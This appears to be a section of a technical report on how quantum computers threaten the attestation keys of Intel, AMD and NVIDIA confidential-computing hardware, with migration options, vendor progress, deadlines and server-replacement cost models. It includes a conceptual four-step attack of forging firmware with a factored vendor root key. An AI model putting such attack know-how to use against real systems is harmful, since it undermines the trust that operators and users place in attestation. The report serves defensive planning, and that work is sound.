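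### Which keys a quantum computer could compute

In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a number x and the public key is a point Q = xB, where B is a fixed, public point. On the curve P-256, an ordinary computer needs about 2¹²⁸ steps to find x from Q. Shor's algorithm, which runs on quantum computers, uses the regular structure of this problem to find x in a time that grows only as a modest power of the key's length. It also factors the large numbers behind RSA. In *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) estimate that RSA and elliptic curves would have zero security left.

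Hash functions lack that structure. The best general quantum attack on them is Grover's algorithm, which searches N possibilities in about √N steps, so finding a 256-bit fused seed would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is infeasible. Someone who used Shor's algorithm to compute an AMD chip's VCEK therefore couldn't reverse the hash chain to recover the seed. They wouldn't need the seed, though, because AMD's certificate service provides the public key for each version, and they could run Shor's algorithm on each new key.

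Intel's platform keys have 128 bits, so Grover's algorithm would need about 2⁶⁴ steps to find one, and the steps have to run one after another. At a million steps a second, the search would take more than half a million years. A million quantum computers working together would shorten it only a thousandfold.

A fused value is safe in this way only if the chip never uses it directly as a private key. The H100's fused identity key is an elliptic-curve private key, so Shor's algorithm would reveal it. On AMD chips, the firmware computes the public ID as an elliptic-curve public key from the older CEK secret, so the same algorithm could recover that secret from the ID. The VCEK's seed is separate, so this would not expose it.

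### How large a quantum computer it would take

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are so prone to errors that one reliable "logical" qubit requires hundreds of physical ones. Mothukuri and Parizi report that the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break 2,048-bit RSA has fallen from about 20 million to under a million, assuming one error per thousand operations.

A quantum computer can be smaller if it only has to break elliptic-curve keys, because they are shorter than RSA keys. In 2017, Roetteler, Naehrig and colleagues estimated that breaking P-256 would take 2,330 logical qubits, compared with 3,484 for P-384 and 6,146 for 3,072-bit RSA. In March 2026, researchers at Google lowered the estimate for a 256-bit curve to about 1,200 logical qubits, and estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could find a private key in minutes. Intel's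 attestation chain, which uses P-256 throughout, would probably be broken before AMD's or NVIDIA's, though their P-384 keys are unlikely to last much longer.

No such machine exists. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, had 105 qubits. According to Mothukuri and Parizi, several manufacturers plan to reach 100,000 physical qubits by the early 2030s, which would give roughly 100 to 400 logical qubits. They also cite a 2024 survey in which quantum computing experts put the chance that a machine will be able to break current cryptography by 2034 at 34%, twice the figure from 2022. That survey predates both reduced estimates above.

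### Recorded prompts and future forgeries

A rule known as Mosca's inequality helps to separate the urgent problems from the others. Let x be the number of years that data has to stay protected, y the years needed to change the cryptography, and z the years until a quantum computer can break it. There is a problem if

x + y > z.

Suppose a medical inference service needs three years to change its encryption, and its patients' prompts should stay private for ten. The service is safe only if no suitable quantum computer appears for 13 years, because someone can record the encrypted prompts today and decrypt them once such a computer exists. US agencies have warned that adversaries may already be recording encrypted data for this purpose. An inference operator could do so especially easily because all the traffic reaches its own network.

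For an attestation report, x is close to zero, because the client checks the report against a fresh challenge within seconds and then has no further use for it. A forgery made in 2036 can't mislead a client that sent its prompt in 2026, so vendors only have to finish the switch to post-quantum signatures before a quantum computer can forge the current ones.

*Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) warns that an attacker can collect signatures now and attack them later. For attestation, this matters when somebody keeps the signed evidence. The safety audits of Schnabl and colleagues are an example, because a developer could later forge an audit and date it 2026. A public log with trustworthy dates would expose the forgery, provided the log doesn't rely on the same signatures.

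Protecting new prompts mostly requires software changes. The program inside the confidential VM and the client's program can agree on a key using ML-KEM, a post-quantum method standardised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), usually combined with an elliptic-curve exchange in case one of the two fails. Neither the fused secret nor the attestation key has to change. The hash d = H(n, pk) stays the same size, however long pk becomes.

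The prompt then travels from the processor to the GPU, and on an H100 that link uses another Diffie-Hellman exchange. If the exchange uses elliptic curves, a hostile host could copy the handshake and the shared buffer today, without an interposer, and decrypt both later with a quantum computer. The prompt would be exposed even if the client's connection to the VM were quantum-safe. Fixing this requires new GPU firmware and a new driver, because the SPDM standard gained post-quantum algorithms only in version 1.4.

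### Signing reports with ML-DSA

NIST's main replacement for ECDSA is ML-DSA. Its security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The post-quantum algorithm sizes below come from D'Onghia and Lioy.

| Algorithm | Public key, bytes | Signature, bytes |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on P-256 (Intel's quotes) | 64 | 64 |
| ECDSA on P-384 (AMD's reports, NVIDIA's GPUs) | 96 | 96 |
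| ML-DSA-44, the smallest version | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-87, the largest version | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| FN-DSA, also based on lattices | 897 to 1,793 | 666 to 1,280 |
| LMS, based on hashes | 32 to 64 | 2,500 to 12,000 |
| SLH-DSA, based on hashes | 32 to 64 | 7,856 to 49,856 |

AMD reports have a fixed size of 1,184 bytes, according to *abi.go*, part of Google's software library for checking them. The signed contents take up 672 bytes and the signature field 512, which is too small for even the smallest FN-DSA signature. With ML-DSA-87, the report would grow to 672 + 4,627 = 5,299 bytes. AMD's firmware currently returns each report to the VM in a single 4,096-byte memory page, so AMD would have to change that interface too. The report contains a number that identifies the signature algorithm, and AMD could assign a new number to ML-DSA, but every program that expects 1,184 bytes would need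 an update.

Intel's quotes vary in length, which makes the change easier, but they carry more signatures. Between the quote and the root that the client already holds, there are four signatures and three public keys. On P-256 these take up 7 × 64 = 448 bytes. With ML-DSA-87 they would take up

4 × 4,627 + 3 × 2,592 = 26,284 bytes.

A client on the internet would hardly notice 26 kilobytes, but they might exceed the memory that Linux reserves for TDX quotes.

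On an Intel server, an update could change the attestation signature without touching the fuses. The quoting enclave is software that derives its ECDSA attestation key from its sealing key, a symmetric secret, so a new version could derive an ML-DSA key from the same source. AMD computes the VCEK in its SEV firmware, which it can also update, and NVIDIA's GPUs derive their attestation key again at each reset. All three would need enough memory and computing time on the chip for ML-DSA, and a careful implementation. D'Onghia and Lioy note that ML-DSA is susceptible to side-channel attacks, which extract keys by measuring things like power use. This is especially worrying for attestation, because the likely attacker owns the server and can request as many signatures as they like.

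A quantum-safe signature only helps if somebody can establish that the new key belongs to a genuine chip.

### Replacing the vendor root certificate

The vendor root certificate is the most attractive target for anyone with a quantum computer. Intel's root public key is in every verifier, and an attacker who used it to compute the private key once could certify any number of fake servers. The certificate is valid until the end of 2049, so its expiry date offers no protection.

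The root key is also the easiest part to replace, since a vendor can introduce an ML-DSA or SLH-DSA root without changing any chip. SLH-DSA's large signatures are less of a problem for a root than for attestation reports, since a root signs rarely and clients can store its signatures.

A new root above the old chip keys adds little security on its own, because the attacker would have to break one chip's ECDSA key instead of the root's. A chip list would limit which chips the attacker could target, although the operator can supply the public keys of its own listed chips.

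### Deriving a new key from an old seed

The argument for keeping today's chips is strongest for AMD. ML-DSA generates a key pair from 32 random-looking bytes, and a hash of the fused seed can supply them. AMD could keep the hash chain that Shen and Qin describe and change just the last step. In the notation used earlier,

new VCEK = G′(F(H(u(m)), "new label")),

where G′ is ML-DSA key generation. The new label ensures that the ECDSA key and the ML-DSA key come from unrelated values. Someone who computed the old VCEK with a quantum computer would learn nothing useful about the new one.

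AMD's records seem to allow this as well. If its certificate service holds the seeds, as seems almost certain, it could compute each chip's new public key and certify it under a new root without any proof from the chip. The chip could be switched off throughout the transition. This works only for chips whose seeds are still secret, which excludes any Milan processor that an attacker has subjected to BadFuse.

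The VLEK is even simpler because AMD certainly has its seed. AMD could derive an ML-DSA key from that seed or a new one and deliver it under the existing symmetric transport key, but it would have to either enlarge the package or send only the short seed.

Intel could use equally simple arithmetic to derive an ML-DSA version of the PCK from a Xeon's existing platform keys, but Xeons have a problem that AMD's chips don't. The server sent those platform keys to Intel in a manifest encrypted with 3,072-bit RSA. An operator who saved the manifest could factor Intel's RSA key years later, decrypt the platform keys and compute every PCK derived from them, including the ML-DSA one. To prevent this, the operator would have to generate new platform keys with microcode that encrypts the manifest using ML-KEM, then register the server again.

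That new registration depends on what Intel kept from the factory. If Intel still has the secret from which a processor's RSA registration key was derived, it can compute an ML-DSA registration key for the same processor. If it kept only the RSA public keys, it can't, and the processor would need another way to register its new key.

The derivation fails for NVIDIA GPUs if it starts from the identity key. A GPU could hash that key and use the result to generate an ML-DSA key, but anyone with a quantum computer could recover the identity key from its certificate and compute the same hash. NVIDIA also says it destroyed its copies of the private keys, so it couldn't calculate the new public key itself.

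### Letting the old key endorse the new one

If the manufacturer has no record of a chip's secret, the chip can introduce a new key by signing it with the old one. The H100 already uses its identity key to certify its attestation key this way.

Suppose NVIDIA released firmware that generates an ML-DSA key and signs it with the ECDSA identity key. Until quantum computers can break ECDSA, that signature is good evidence that the new key belongs to the GPU. After that, anyone with such a computer can forge a signature on a key of their own and backdate it, since a signature alone doesn't show when it was made.

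The endorsement therefore has to reach NVIDIA while ECDSA is still trustworthy. NVIDIA would check it, issue an ML-DSA certificate under a quantum-safe root, and close enrolment before the deadline. From then on, verifiers would rely on NVIDIA's certificate and ignore the old signature. GPUs left in storage or not updated in time would miss enrolment. An attacker who had already stolen an identity key could also enrol a key of their own.

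NVIDIA hasn't published whether K, the fused secret behind the H100's attestation key, is separate from its identity key, and that determines whether an H100 could do this. The new key has to stay the same after every reset, so the GPU must either store it safely or derive it from another secret. If K is separate, the GPU could derive a permanent ML-DSA identity key from K alone and use it to certify later attestation keys. If K is the identity key, a quantum computer would reveal K and therefore the ML-DSA key derived from it.

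Intel could use endorsement for the registration keys. A processor would sign its new ML-DSA registration key with its RSA registration key, and Intel would record the endorsement before RSA becomes unsafe.

### The firmware check in the boot ROM

Derivation and endorsement both depend on the chip running the vendor's firmware, but no update can change the boot ROM's signature check on that firmware.

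On the AMD chips Buhren and colleagues studied, the boot ROM stores a hash of AMD's public root key, which is 4,096-bit RSA. The hash is safe from quantum computers, but anyone who factored the key could sign firmware for every processor in the product line.

An attacker with one of those processors could then do the following:

1. Write firmware that copies out the secrets it receives, and label it version 255.
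2. Sign it with the computed root key and install it.
3. Let the boot ROM accept it and pass it values from the top of the hash chain.
4. Compute the chip's new ML-DSA key for any version and sign reports on another computer.

The derived ML-DSA key would be safe from an outsider who has only public certificates, but not from an operator who has the server, and the operator is the main suspected attacker in an inference service.

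AMD could add a hash-based signature check to its updatable boot loader. But the forged firmware would replace the boot loader, so the check would never run. The code-hashing design that Buhren and colleagues proposed would block this attack, but only in new chips.

Intel's older Xeons have the same problem with microcode. Someone who could forge a signature on microcode with a high SVN could probably obtain the platform keys and compute the PCK. The code that checks a microcode update must run before the update, and is presumably fixed in the processor.

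This is why the vendors began with firmware. D'Onghia and Lioy recommend hash-based signatures for secure boot because their security depends only on well-studied hash functions, and the signatures must remain trustworthy for the life of the device. An LMS signer must never reuse a one-time key, so it must keep an exact record of the keys it has used. A vendor that signs a few firmware releases a year can keep that record in a guarded room. The device only checks signatures, so it needs no record.

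LMS is poorly suited to attestation because the chip would have to keep track of used one-time keys itself while signing reports on demand. The machine's operator might restore an old copy of its storage, which could make the chip reuse a key. Two reports signed with the same one-time key could give the operator enough information to forge more reports.

### Vendors' progress by late 2026

| Vendor | Quantum-resistant firmware or microcode check | Quantum-resistant attestation |
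|---|---|---|
| Intel | Microcode on Xeon 6 with P-cores, from 2024 | No product identified |
| AMD | LMS on EPYC 9006, from 2026 | No product identified |
| NVIDIA | Some ConnectX-9 network cards | No product identified for GPUs |

Intel (2026) says it introduced a quantum-resistant microcode check and memory encryption in PCs in 2023, with Core Ultra Series 1. It brought both to servers in 2024, with the Xeon 6 models that use P-cores, Intel's larger type of processor core. Earlier Xeons that support TDX evidently lack the new check. In its post-quantum roadmap, Intel describes firmware signing as "nearing completion" and new standards for signatures and key exchange as in progress. It also promises quantum-resistant algorithms throughout all new platforms by 2030, but this promise does not cover platforms sold before then.

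Quantum-safe memory encryption uses longer symmetric keys and is separate from signatures. Intel calls itself the first chip maker to offer it in PCs and servers. The claim seems doubtful for servers, because AMD lists 256-bit memory encryption from its EPYC 8004 and 9004 processors onwards, and the 9004 series came out in 2022. Longer keys don't stop TEE.fail, which doesn't need to break the encryption.

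Neither Intel's roadmap nor *Securing the Future*, Intel's overview of post-quantum readiness, mentions the signatures on SGX or TDX quotes. The overview does mention adding post-quantum cryptography to SPDM, which matters for links to GPUs. Replacing SGX would be a natural time to change the quote signatures too. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* links the move to TDX with new post-quantum cryptography, which could include attestation, but Intel hasn't specifically committed to that.

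AMD's first server processors with post-quantum support are the EPYC 9006 series, code-named Venice. *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* (xpu.pub, 2026) described them as shipping in July. AMD's list of features by generation shows an integrated Caliptra block and post-quantum support "(LMS only)" for Venice, and no post-quantum support for any earlier EPYC. The support is almost certainly for firmware checks, because LMS is a poor fit for signing attestation reports.

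CHIPS Alliance (2025), which hosts Caliptra, lists ML-DSA-87 and "Quantum Resilient DICE" among the features of Caliptra 2.0. The first version of Caliptra could check firmware with LMS but used ECDSA for the chip's identity, which would match AMD's description of Venice. AMD doesn't state which version it used, or whether Caliptra's identity has any role in SEV-SNP reports.

NVIDIA's clearest progress is in its network cards. The ConnectX-9 uses hybrid post-quantum and traditional cryptography to check firmware at start-up and during updates, and stores its root-of-trust key in on-chip fuses. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 SuperNIC*, a November 2025 datasheet, mentions post-quantum support only for secure boot and updates, and lists attestation separately, using SPDM 1.1 and 1.2. NVIDIA (2025) gives SHA-384 and P-384 as the algorithms for attesting its network devices.

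NVIDIA's ordering list has two versions of the C9180 card with the same ports, speed and bracket, and their descriptions differ only in that one is labeled "PQC Ready". The manual doesn't explain the label, but the separate part numbers suggest that NVIDIA decides this at the factory and that a buyer of the other card can't add it later.

The Trusted Computing Group has now defined what "post-quantum ready" means for TPMs, which some designs use for a second signature. Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026) reports that buyers can check a vendor's claims against version 1.07 of the group's TPM profile before they purchase. Buyers of confidential computing servers have no equivalent profile, and a processor sold as "post-quantum ready" may still sign every attestation report with ECDSA.

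### Official deadlines

According to Doroz's *Accelerated Quantum Supercomputing and PQC*, NIST's timetable deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve signatures of 112-bit strength in 2030 and disallows RSA and elliptic-curve signatures of any strength in 2035. Strength here means resistance to ordinary computers, and 2,048-bit RSA has about 112 bits. The P-256, P-384 and longer RSA keys in these attestation chains are all stronger than that, so only the 2035 date applies to them. Intel's root certificate expires 14 years after that date.

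The US National Security Agency (NSA) is stricter, though its rules cover only US national security systems. Its list of approved algorithms, CNSA 2.0, requires ML-DSA-87 for general signatures and allows LMS for firmware. Under the NSA's December 2024 schedule, new equipment for these systems must comply from January 1, 2027, unless the NSA specifies otherwise. Agencies have until the end of 2030 to phase out equipment that can't support the new algorithms, and the algorithms become mandatory at the end of 2031.

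A server that checks firmware with LMS but signs attestations with ECDSA would meet only the firmware part of those rules. If its vendor later moves attestation to ML-DSA in an update, the LMS check provides a sound basis for trusting the new key. No update can provide that basis on a server whose boot ROM checks firmware with RSA.

Verifiers will also need deadlines for rejecting reports signed only with ECDSA. As long as a client accepts these reports from older machines, an attacker with a quantum computer can impersonate one of those machines, even if newer servers have ML-DSA keys. The same applies to reports that carry both signatures if the client accepts either one. Clients are protected only once they require a valid ML-DSA signature, which means refusing every server that can't produce one.

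## Hardware refresh cycles and the pace of migration

The capacity a client loses by refusing old servers depends on how quickly their owners replace them. If a chip can't move to a new root through software, because its boot ROM relies on RSA or its fused secret has leaked, owners can migrate only as fast as they buy new hardware.

### How long servers stay in use

Cloud companies state in their accounts how long they expect to use their servers, because they spread the purchase price over that period. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, finds that server lives of three or four years used to be common, but most are now five or six. Microsoft raised its estimate from four years to six in its 2023 fiscal year. Its later annual reports, as Hudson Labs quotes them, give a range of two to six years for servers and network equipment. Alphabet also moved from four years to six in 2023.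 Meta uses five and a half years for most of its equipment. Amazon cut its estimate for some equipment from six years to five in early 2025, citing the pace of AI development.

(Microsoft's change from 15 years to 25, which it announced in July 2026, applies to data centres and office buildings, not to the machines in them.)

These are accounting estimates, and a machine can outlast them. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Google Cloud shut down its last NVIDIA P100 GPUs in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and that Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. Both ages are counted from the chip's launch, so a card bought two years after launch served two years less. Neither company retired the chips because they had stopped working. On one American research cluster with 448 A100s and 608 H100s, the operators replaced six cards during the periods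 Zeoli cites, which is less than 1% a year. Old roots therefore disappear when owners decide that newer machines earn more for the same space and electricity, rather than through wear.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far this migration has gone at a given company. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) had to reconstruct Meta's fleet from public data, even though Meta has said more about its chip counts than its rivals.

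### When new generations arrive

| Vendor | Generations with confidential computing, and the year each went on sale |
|---|---|
| Intel (TDX) | 4th and 5th generation Xeon (2023), Xeon 6 (2024), Diamond Rapids (2027, by current plans) |
| AMD (SEV-SNP) | Milan (2021), Genoa (2022), Turin (2024), Venice (2026) |
| NVIDIA | Hopper (2022, with software for confidential computing from 2023), Blackwell (2024), Vera Rubin (2026) |

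AMD and NVIDIA now release a new hardware generation about every two years. If either company leaves quantum-resistant attestation out of one generation, its customers wait roughly another two years for hardware that might include it.

At Intel the wait has been longer. Fudzilla's *Intel axes its next mainstream Xeon platform* (2025) still put the expected launch of Diamond Rapids in the second half of 2026. TrendForce's *Intel Unveils Three AI Architectures at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Intel had moved it to 2027 by August 2026. Roach (2026), in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*, describes a Diamond Rapids server already running at a partner's booth in November.

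Intel also cancelled the cheaper version of Diamond Rapids with eight memory channels, which was to replace the mainstream Xeon 6700P and 6500P. Companies that buy those models may well keep buying them after Diamond Rapids comes out, so purchases probably won't all switch to the new chips at launch.

### A model of replacement

Suppose that every machine lasts L years, that the owner buys the same number each year, and that from year T onwards every machine the owner buys can use the new root. The share of old machines in year t is then

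1 − (t − T)/L,

until it reaches zero at T + L. A machine counts as new if a later update can give it quantum-safe attestation that clients have good reason to trust. It doesn't need to sign with ML-DSA on the day of delivery.

All the inputs are assumptions. L = 6 is at the upper end of what the companies report. T = 2028 is a guess, perhaps an optimistic one, since no vendor has yet announced a server processor or GPU with quantum-resistant attestation reports, and Intel's promise for its new platforms has a deadline of 2030. With these values, an owner has replaced two of the six years' worth of machines by the start of 2030, so two thirds are still old. That share falls to one third by the start of 2032 and to zero by the start of 2034.

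The table shows what happens to the old share when one assumption changes. Each column gives the position at the start of the year.

| Case | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2034 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 6, T = 2028 | 67% | 50% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Purchases switch two years later | 100% | 83% | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| Machines last five years | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Machines last eight years | 75% | 63% | 50% | 25% | 13% |
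| Owners resell half their machines, which run for two more years | 71% | 57% | 43% | 14% | 7% |
| Owners replace CPUs and GPUs independently | 89% | 75% | 56% | 0% | 0% |

A two-year delay does the most damage in the later years, and it takes only one missed product generation to cause it.

In the resale case, the percentages cover first and second owners together. At the start of 2034, first owners have no old machines left, but second owners are running old machines equal in number to a sixth of the first owners' fleet, or one in seven of all machines in use. A cloud company could truthfully announce that it had finished migrating while its former GPUs were still serving prompts elsewhere.

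An attested GPU server needs a sound root of trust in both its processor and its GPU. If a third of the processors and a third of the GPUs are new at the start of 2030, and the owner replaces the two on unrelated schedules, only a ninth of the servers have both. Companies mostly buy GPU servers whole, which avoids this mismatch, but such a server counts as new only if it was bought after both the processor and GPU lines had switched to sound roots.

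Suppose a company has bought only Xeon 6 servers with P-cores since the start of 2025. Suppose also that Intel can move these processors to ML-DSA with an update, since their microcode check is already quantum-resistant. All the company's processors would then be ready by 2031. But if no suitable GPU went on sale before 2028, half its servers would still fail a client's check in 2031 because of their GPUs.

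### Uneven purchases

The assumption of even purchases is false at present. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) puts Microsoft's capital spending at $41.0 billion for the quarter that ended in June, up 70% in a year. Higher prices account for some of that increase, so the number of machines has grown by less than 70%.

The effect on the share of old machines depends on whether purchases keep growing. If they grow steadily by 20% a year, new machines soon outnumber the old, which make up about 22% of the fleet at the start of 2032, compared with 33% in the basic model. If owners instead buy at double the usual rate in 2026 and 2027 and then return to normal, half the fleet is old at the start of 2032, because the machines from those two years don't retire until 2032 and 2033. An investment boom just before a change of root is the worst case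 for migration, and most of the chips that companies are installing now have the old root.

Neither pattern alters the year in which the last old machine retires, which depends only on T and L.

### Comparison with the official deadlines

In the basic model, the fleet has no old machines left a year before NIST's 2035 deadline. That margin disappears if purchases switch two years late, or if owners keep machines for eight years, as they have kept some GPUs. To have no old machines at deadline D without retiring any early, an owner must switch all purchases by D − L, where L is the machines' service life. For a 2035 deadline and a six-year service life, that means the start of 2029.

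The NSA's stricter rules leave four years, from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, between the first compliant purchases and the removal of old equipment. Servers were commonly kept for about that long before the cloud companies extended their lives. An owner that keeps servers for six years would have to retire those bought in 2025 and 2026, a third of the fleet, early. Extending server lives improves a company's reported profits but makes this deadline harder to meet.

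The share of machines that are old measures how much capacity verifiers would lose by refusing them. It doesn't measure the risk of accepting them, since a forger needs only one old chip, and such chips become cheap and easy to find when large owners sell off a generation. As old machines are replaced, clients can start refusing them without losing too much capacity.

### The retirement of SGX

Intel has begun a scheduled retirement of SGX, which gives some idea of how long such a change takes. In a newsroom statement on October 9, 2026, it announced that Diamond Rapids will be the last Xeon generation with SGX. Tom's Hardware points out that Intel had brought SGX to its mainstream servers only five years earlier.

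Antipov (2026) reports in *Конец эпохи SGX* ("The end of the SGX era") that Intel will support existing platforms and supply security updates until the early 2030s. Intel has also published a transition guide that directs developers to TDX and to confidential containers, which are packaged programs with the same kind of hardware protection. The move takes more than recompiling, and Antipov expects that organisations using SGX to check particular components will rethink their designs.

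| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| SGX reaches mainstream Xeon servers | 2021 |
| Intel announces the end of SGX | October 2026 |
| Diamond Rapids, the last generation with SGX, goes on sale | 2027, by current plans |
| Security updates end | Early 2030s, with no exact date yet |

The last two rows may conflict. Suppose a company buys Diamond Rapids servers at the start of 2029, before their successor is available, and keeps them for six years, until the start of 2035. If Intel stopped SGX updates at the end of 2032, the servers would run for their last two years without SGX fixes.

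This could affect inference operators who have never written an SGX program, because today's TDX quotes depend on an SGX enclave. Once Intel stops servicing a processor, the server can lose its ability to attest even though it still runs models. For Diamond Rapids, much depends on whether Intel's new SGX-free quoting method is ready in time and covers that generation. For attested inference, L is therefore the shorter of the time the owner wants to keep the machine and the time the vendor supports its attestation.

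Retirements that involve only software also run late. Intel planned to switch off versions 2 and 3 of its certificate service on October 31, 2025. Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, announced a six-month delay to April 30, 2026, and Intel then added another two weeks, although customers only had to update their programs to use version 4. A migration that also requires new processors would probably run at least as late.

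### Replacement after a leak

A leaked attestation key can force hardware replacement at any point in the refresh cycle. Replacement is most expensive when a flaw exposes the keys in every chip of a product line and clients begin to refuse all of those chips.

A company can't upgrade an AMD Milan server by replacing only the processor. AMD's newer Genoa and Turin processors use a different socket and DDR5 memory, so the company also needs a new motherboard and new memory. If the server holds GPUs, the company may be able to move them to the new machine, but they will be out of use for a while.

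In 2025, after the WireTap attack on SGX, Phala shut down all its SGX computing infrastructure and stopped admitting SGX machines to its network. It could act quickly because it already had TDX and NVIDIA hardware to move to, and because much of the loss fell on the outside owners of SGX machines.

An emergency replacement is only worthwhile if the new chips lack the flaw, and buyers may struggle to confirm that quickly. For example, Intel lists the optional memory integrity mode for 5th generation Xeons and for Xeon 6 with P-cores, so a buyer who rushed to replace 3rd generation Xeons with second-hand 4th generation ones would gain TDX but not that mode.

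The replacement model also gives a rough cost. If s is the share of old machines, their remaining lives are spread evenly between nothing and a fraction s of a full life. Retiring all of them at once therefore wastes

s × s/2 = s²/2

of what the whole fleet cost. In the basic model this is 50% at the start of 2028, 22% in 2030 and about 6% in 2032. Scheduled replacement wastes nothing, since every machine serves its full life.

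Take a company with 1,000 GPU servers that cost $400,000 each (again an assumption). A flaw that condemns all its old machines at the start of 2030 has these effects:

- The company writes off about $89 million of unused service life.
- It has to buy 667 servers at once, which is four years' worth of its normal purchases, for about $267 million at the usual price.
- If scarcity and haste add 30% to the price, it pays another $80 million.

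The company also loses revenue until the new servers arrive. If the same flaw is discovered two years later, the write-off is only about $22 million and the company needs 333 servers.

Retiring equipment early can be costly even without an emergency. Cooper reports that Amazon took about $920 million in accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment it had decided to retire early for commercial reasons.

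I have found no reliable figure for how much a shortage would raise the price of a rushed order, so the 30% above is only an illustration.

Directions on Microsoft (2026) describes data centre components as increasingly expensive, though the size of the increase is less clear. It reports that two thirds of the $41 billion Microsoft spent went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, and that Microsoft expected to spend over $50 billion in the following quarter. A small inference provider that suddenly needs several hundred servers has to compete with orders of that size, and the delay may hurt it more than the higher price.

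Large clouds can respond more cheaply by moving servers that clients no longer accept for attested inference to other customers and assigning newer ones to the attested service. The older servers can still do ordinary work, and attested inference is a small part of what these companies run. A provider that sells only attested inference can't do this, so a flaw that a large cloud could handle by reassigning machines could put that provider out of business.

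### What buyers can ask for

Buyers have the most influence before they order, and some useful requests need no new hardware.

The simplest commitment to ask for is a servicing date. A company that plans to use a server for six years can ask the vendor to commit to TCB recoveries and positive attestation results for six years from delivery. If the period runs from the product's launch instead, someone who buys late gets much less of it. For Diamond Rapids, a buyer could ask Intel to replace "early 2030s" with a specific date and to say which quoting method will still work after that date.

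Updatable algorithms are harder to specify, because a vendor can truthfully call a chip updatable when the part that matters is fixed. A buyer could ask whether each processor or GPU has a boot ROM that checks firmware with a quantum-resistant signature, whether the chip has enough memory and speed to sign with ML-DSA, and whether its interfaces can carry the longer reports. The most convincing answer would be test firmware that runs on the chip model for sale and produces a report signed with ML-DSA. The buyer should also get the exact part number in writing, since NVIDIA sells otherwise identical network cards with and without post-quantum support.

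Intel's platform registration is a partial precedent for documented re-enrolment. According to Intel's *Services to Meet Today’s Heightened Security Demands*, it covers Xeon Scalable processors from the 3rd generation onwards. Buyers could ask Intel to document what happens when a processor's hardware key has leaked. They could ask AMD and NVIDIA which secrets or records each company kept from the factory, and whether it could use them to certify a new type of key on a chip already in service. Vendors could answer these questions today, and buyers would then know whether the move to post-quantum signatures requires new chips.

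A spare key slot, with a locked reserve secret that the manufacturer has already enrolled, has to be built into the chip. Because chips take years to design, a request for one now would probably affect machines that go on sale around the end of the decade. Only the largest cloud companies buy enough chips to influence the design, but they need the spare slot least because they can reassign old machines.

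Smaller buyers can shift some of the risk through their contracts. A company could lease its servers for three years instead of buying them for six, which would halve the time until its fleet had no affected machines after a switch, although the lessor would probably pass the old ones to somebody else. It could also ask for a warranty under which the vendor replaces a chip if someone shows that software alone can extract its fused secret. BadFuse would have met that condition, but at present the owner of a Milan server bears the whole cost of the flaw, even though only AMD could have prevented it.
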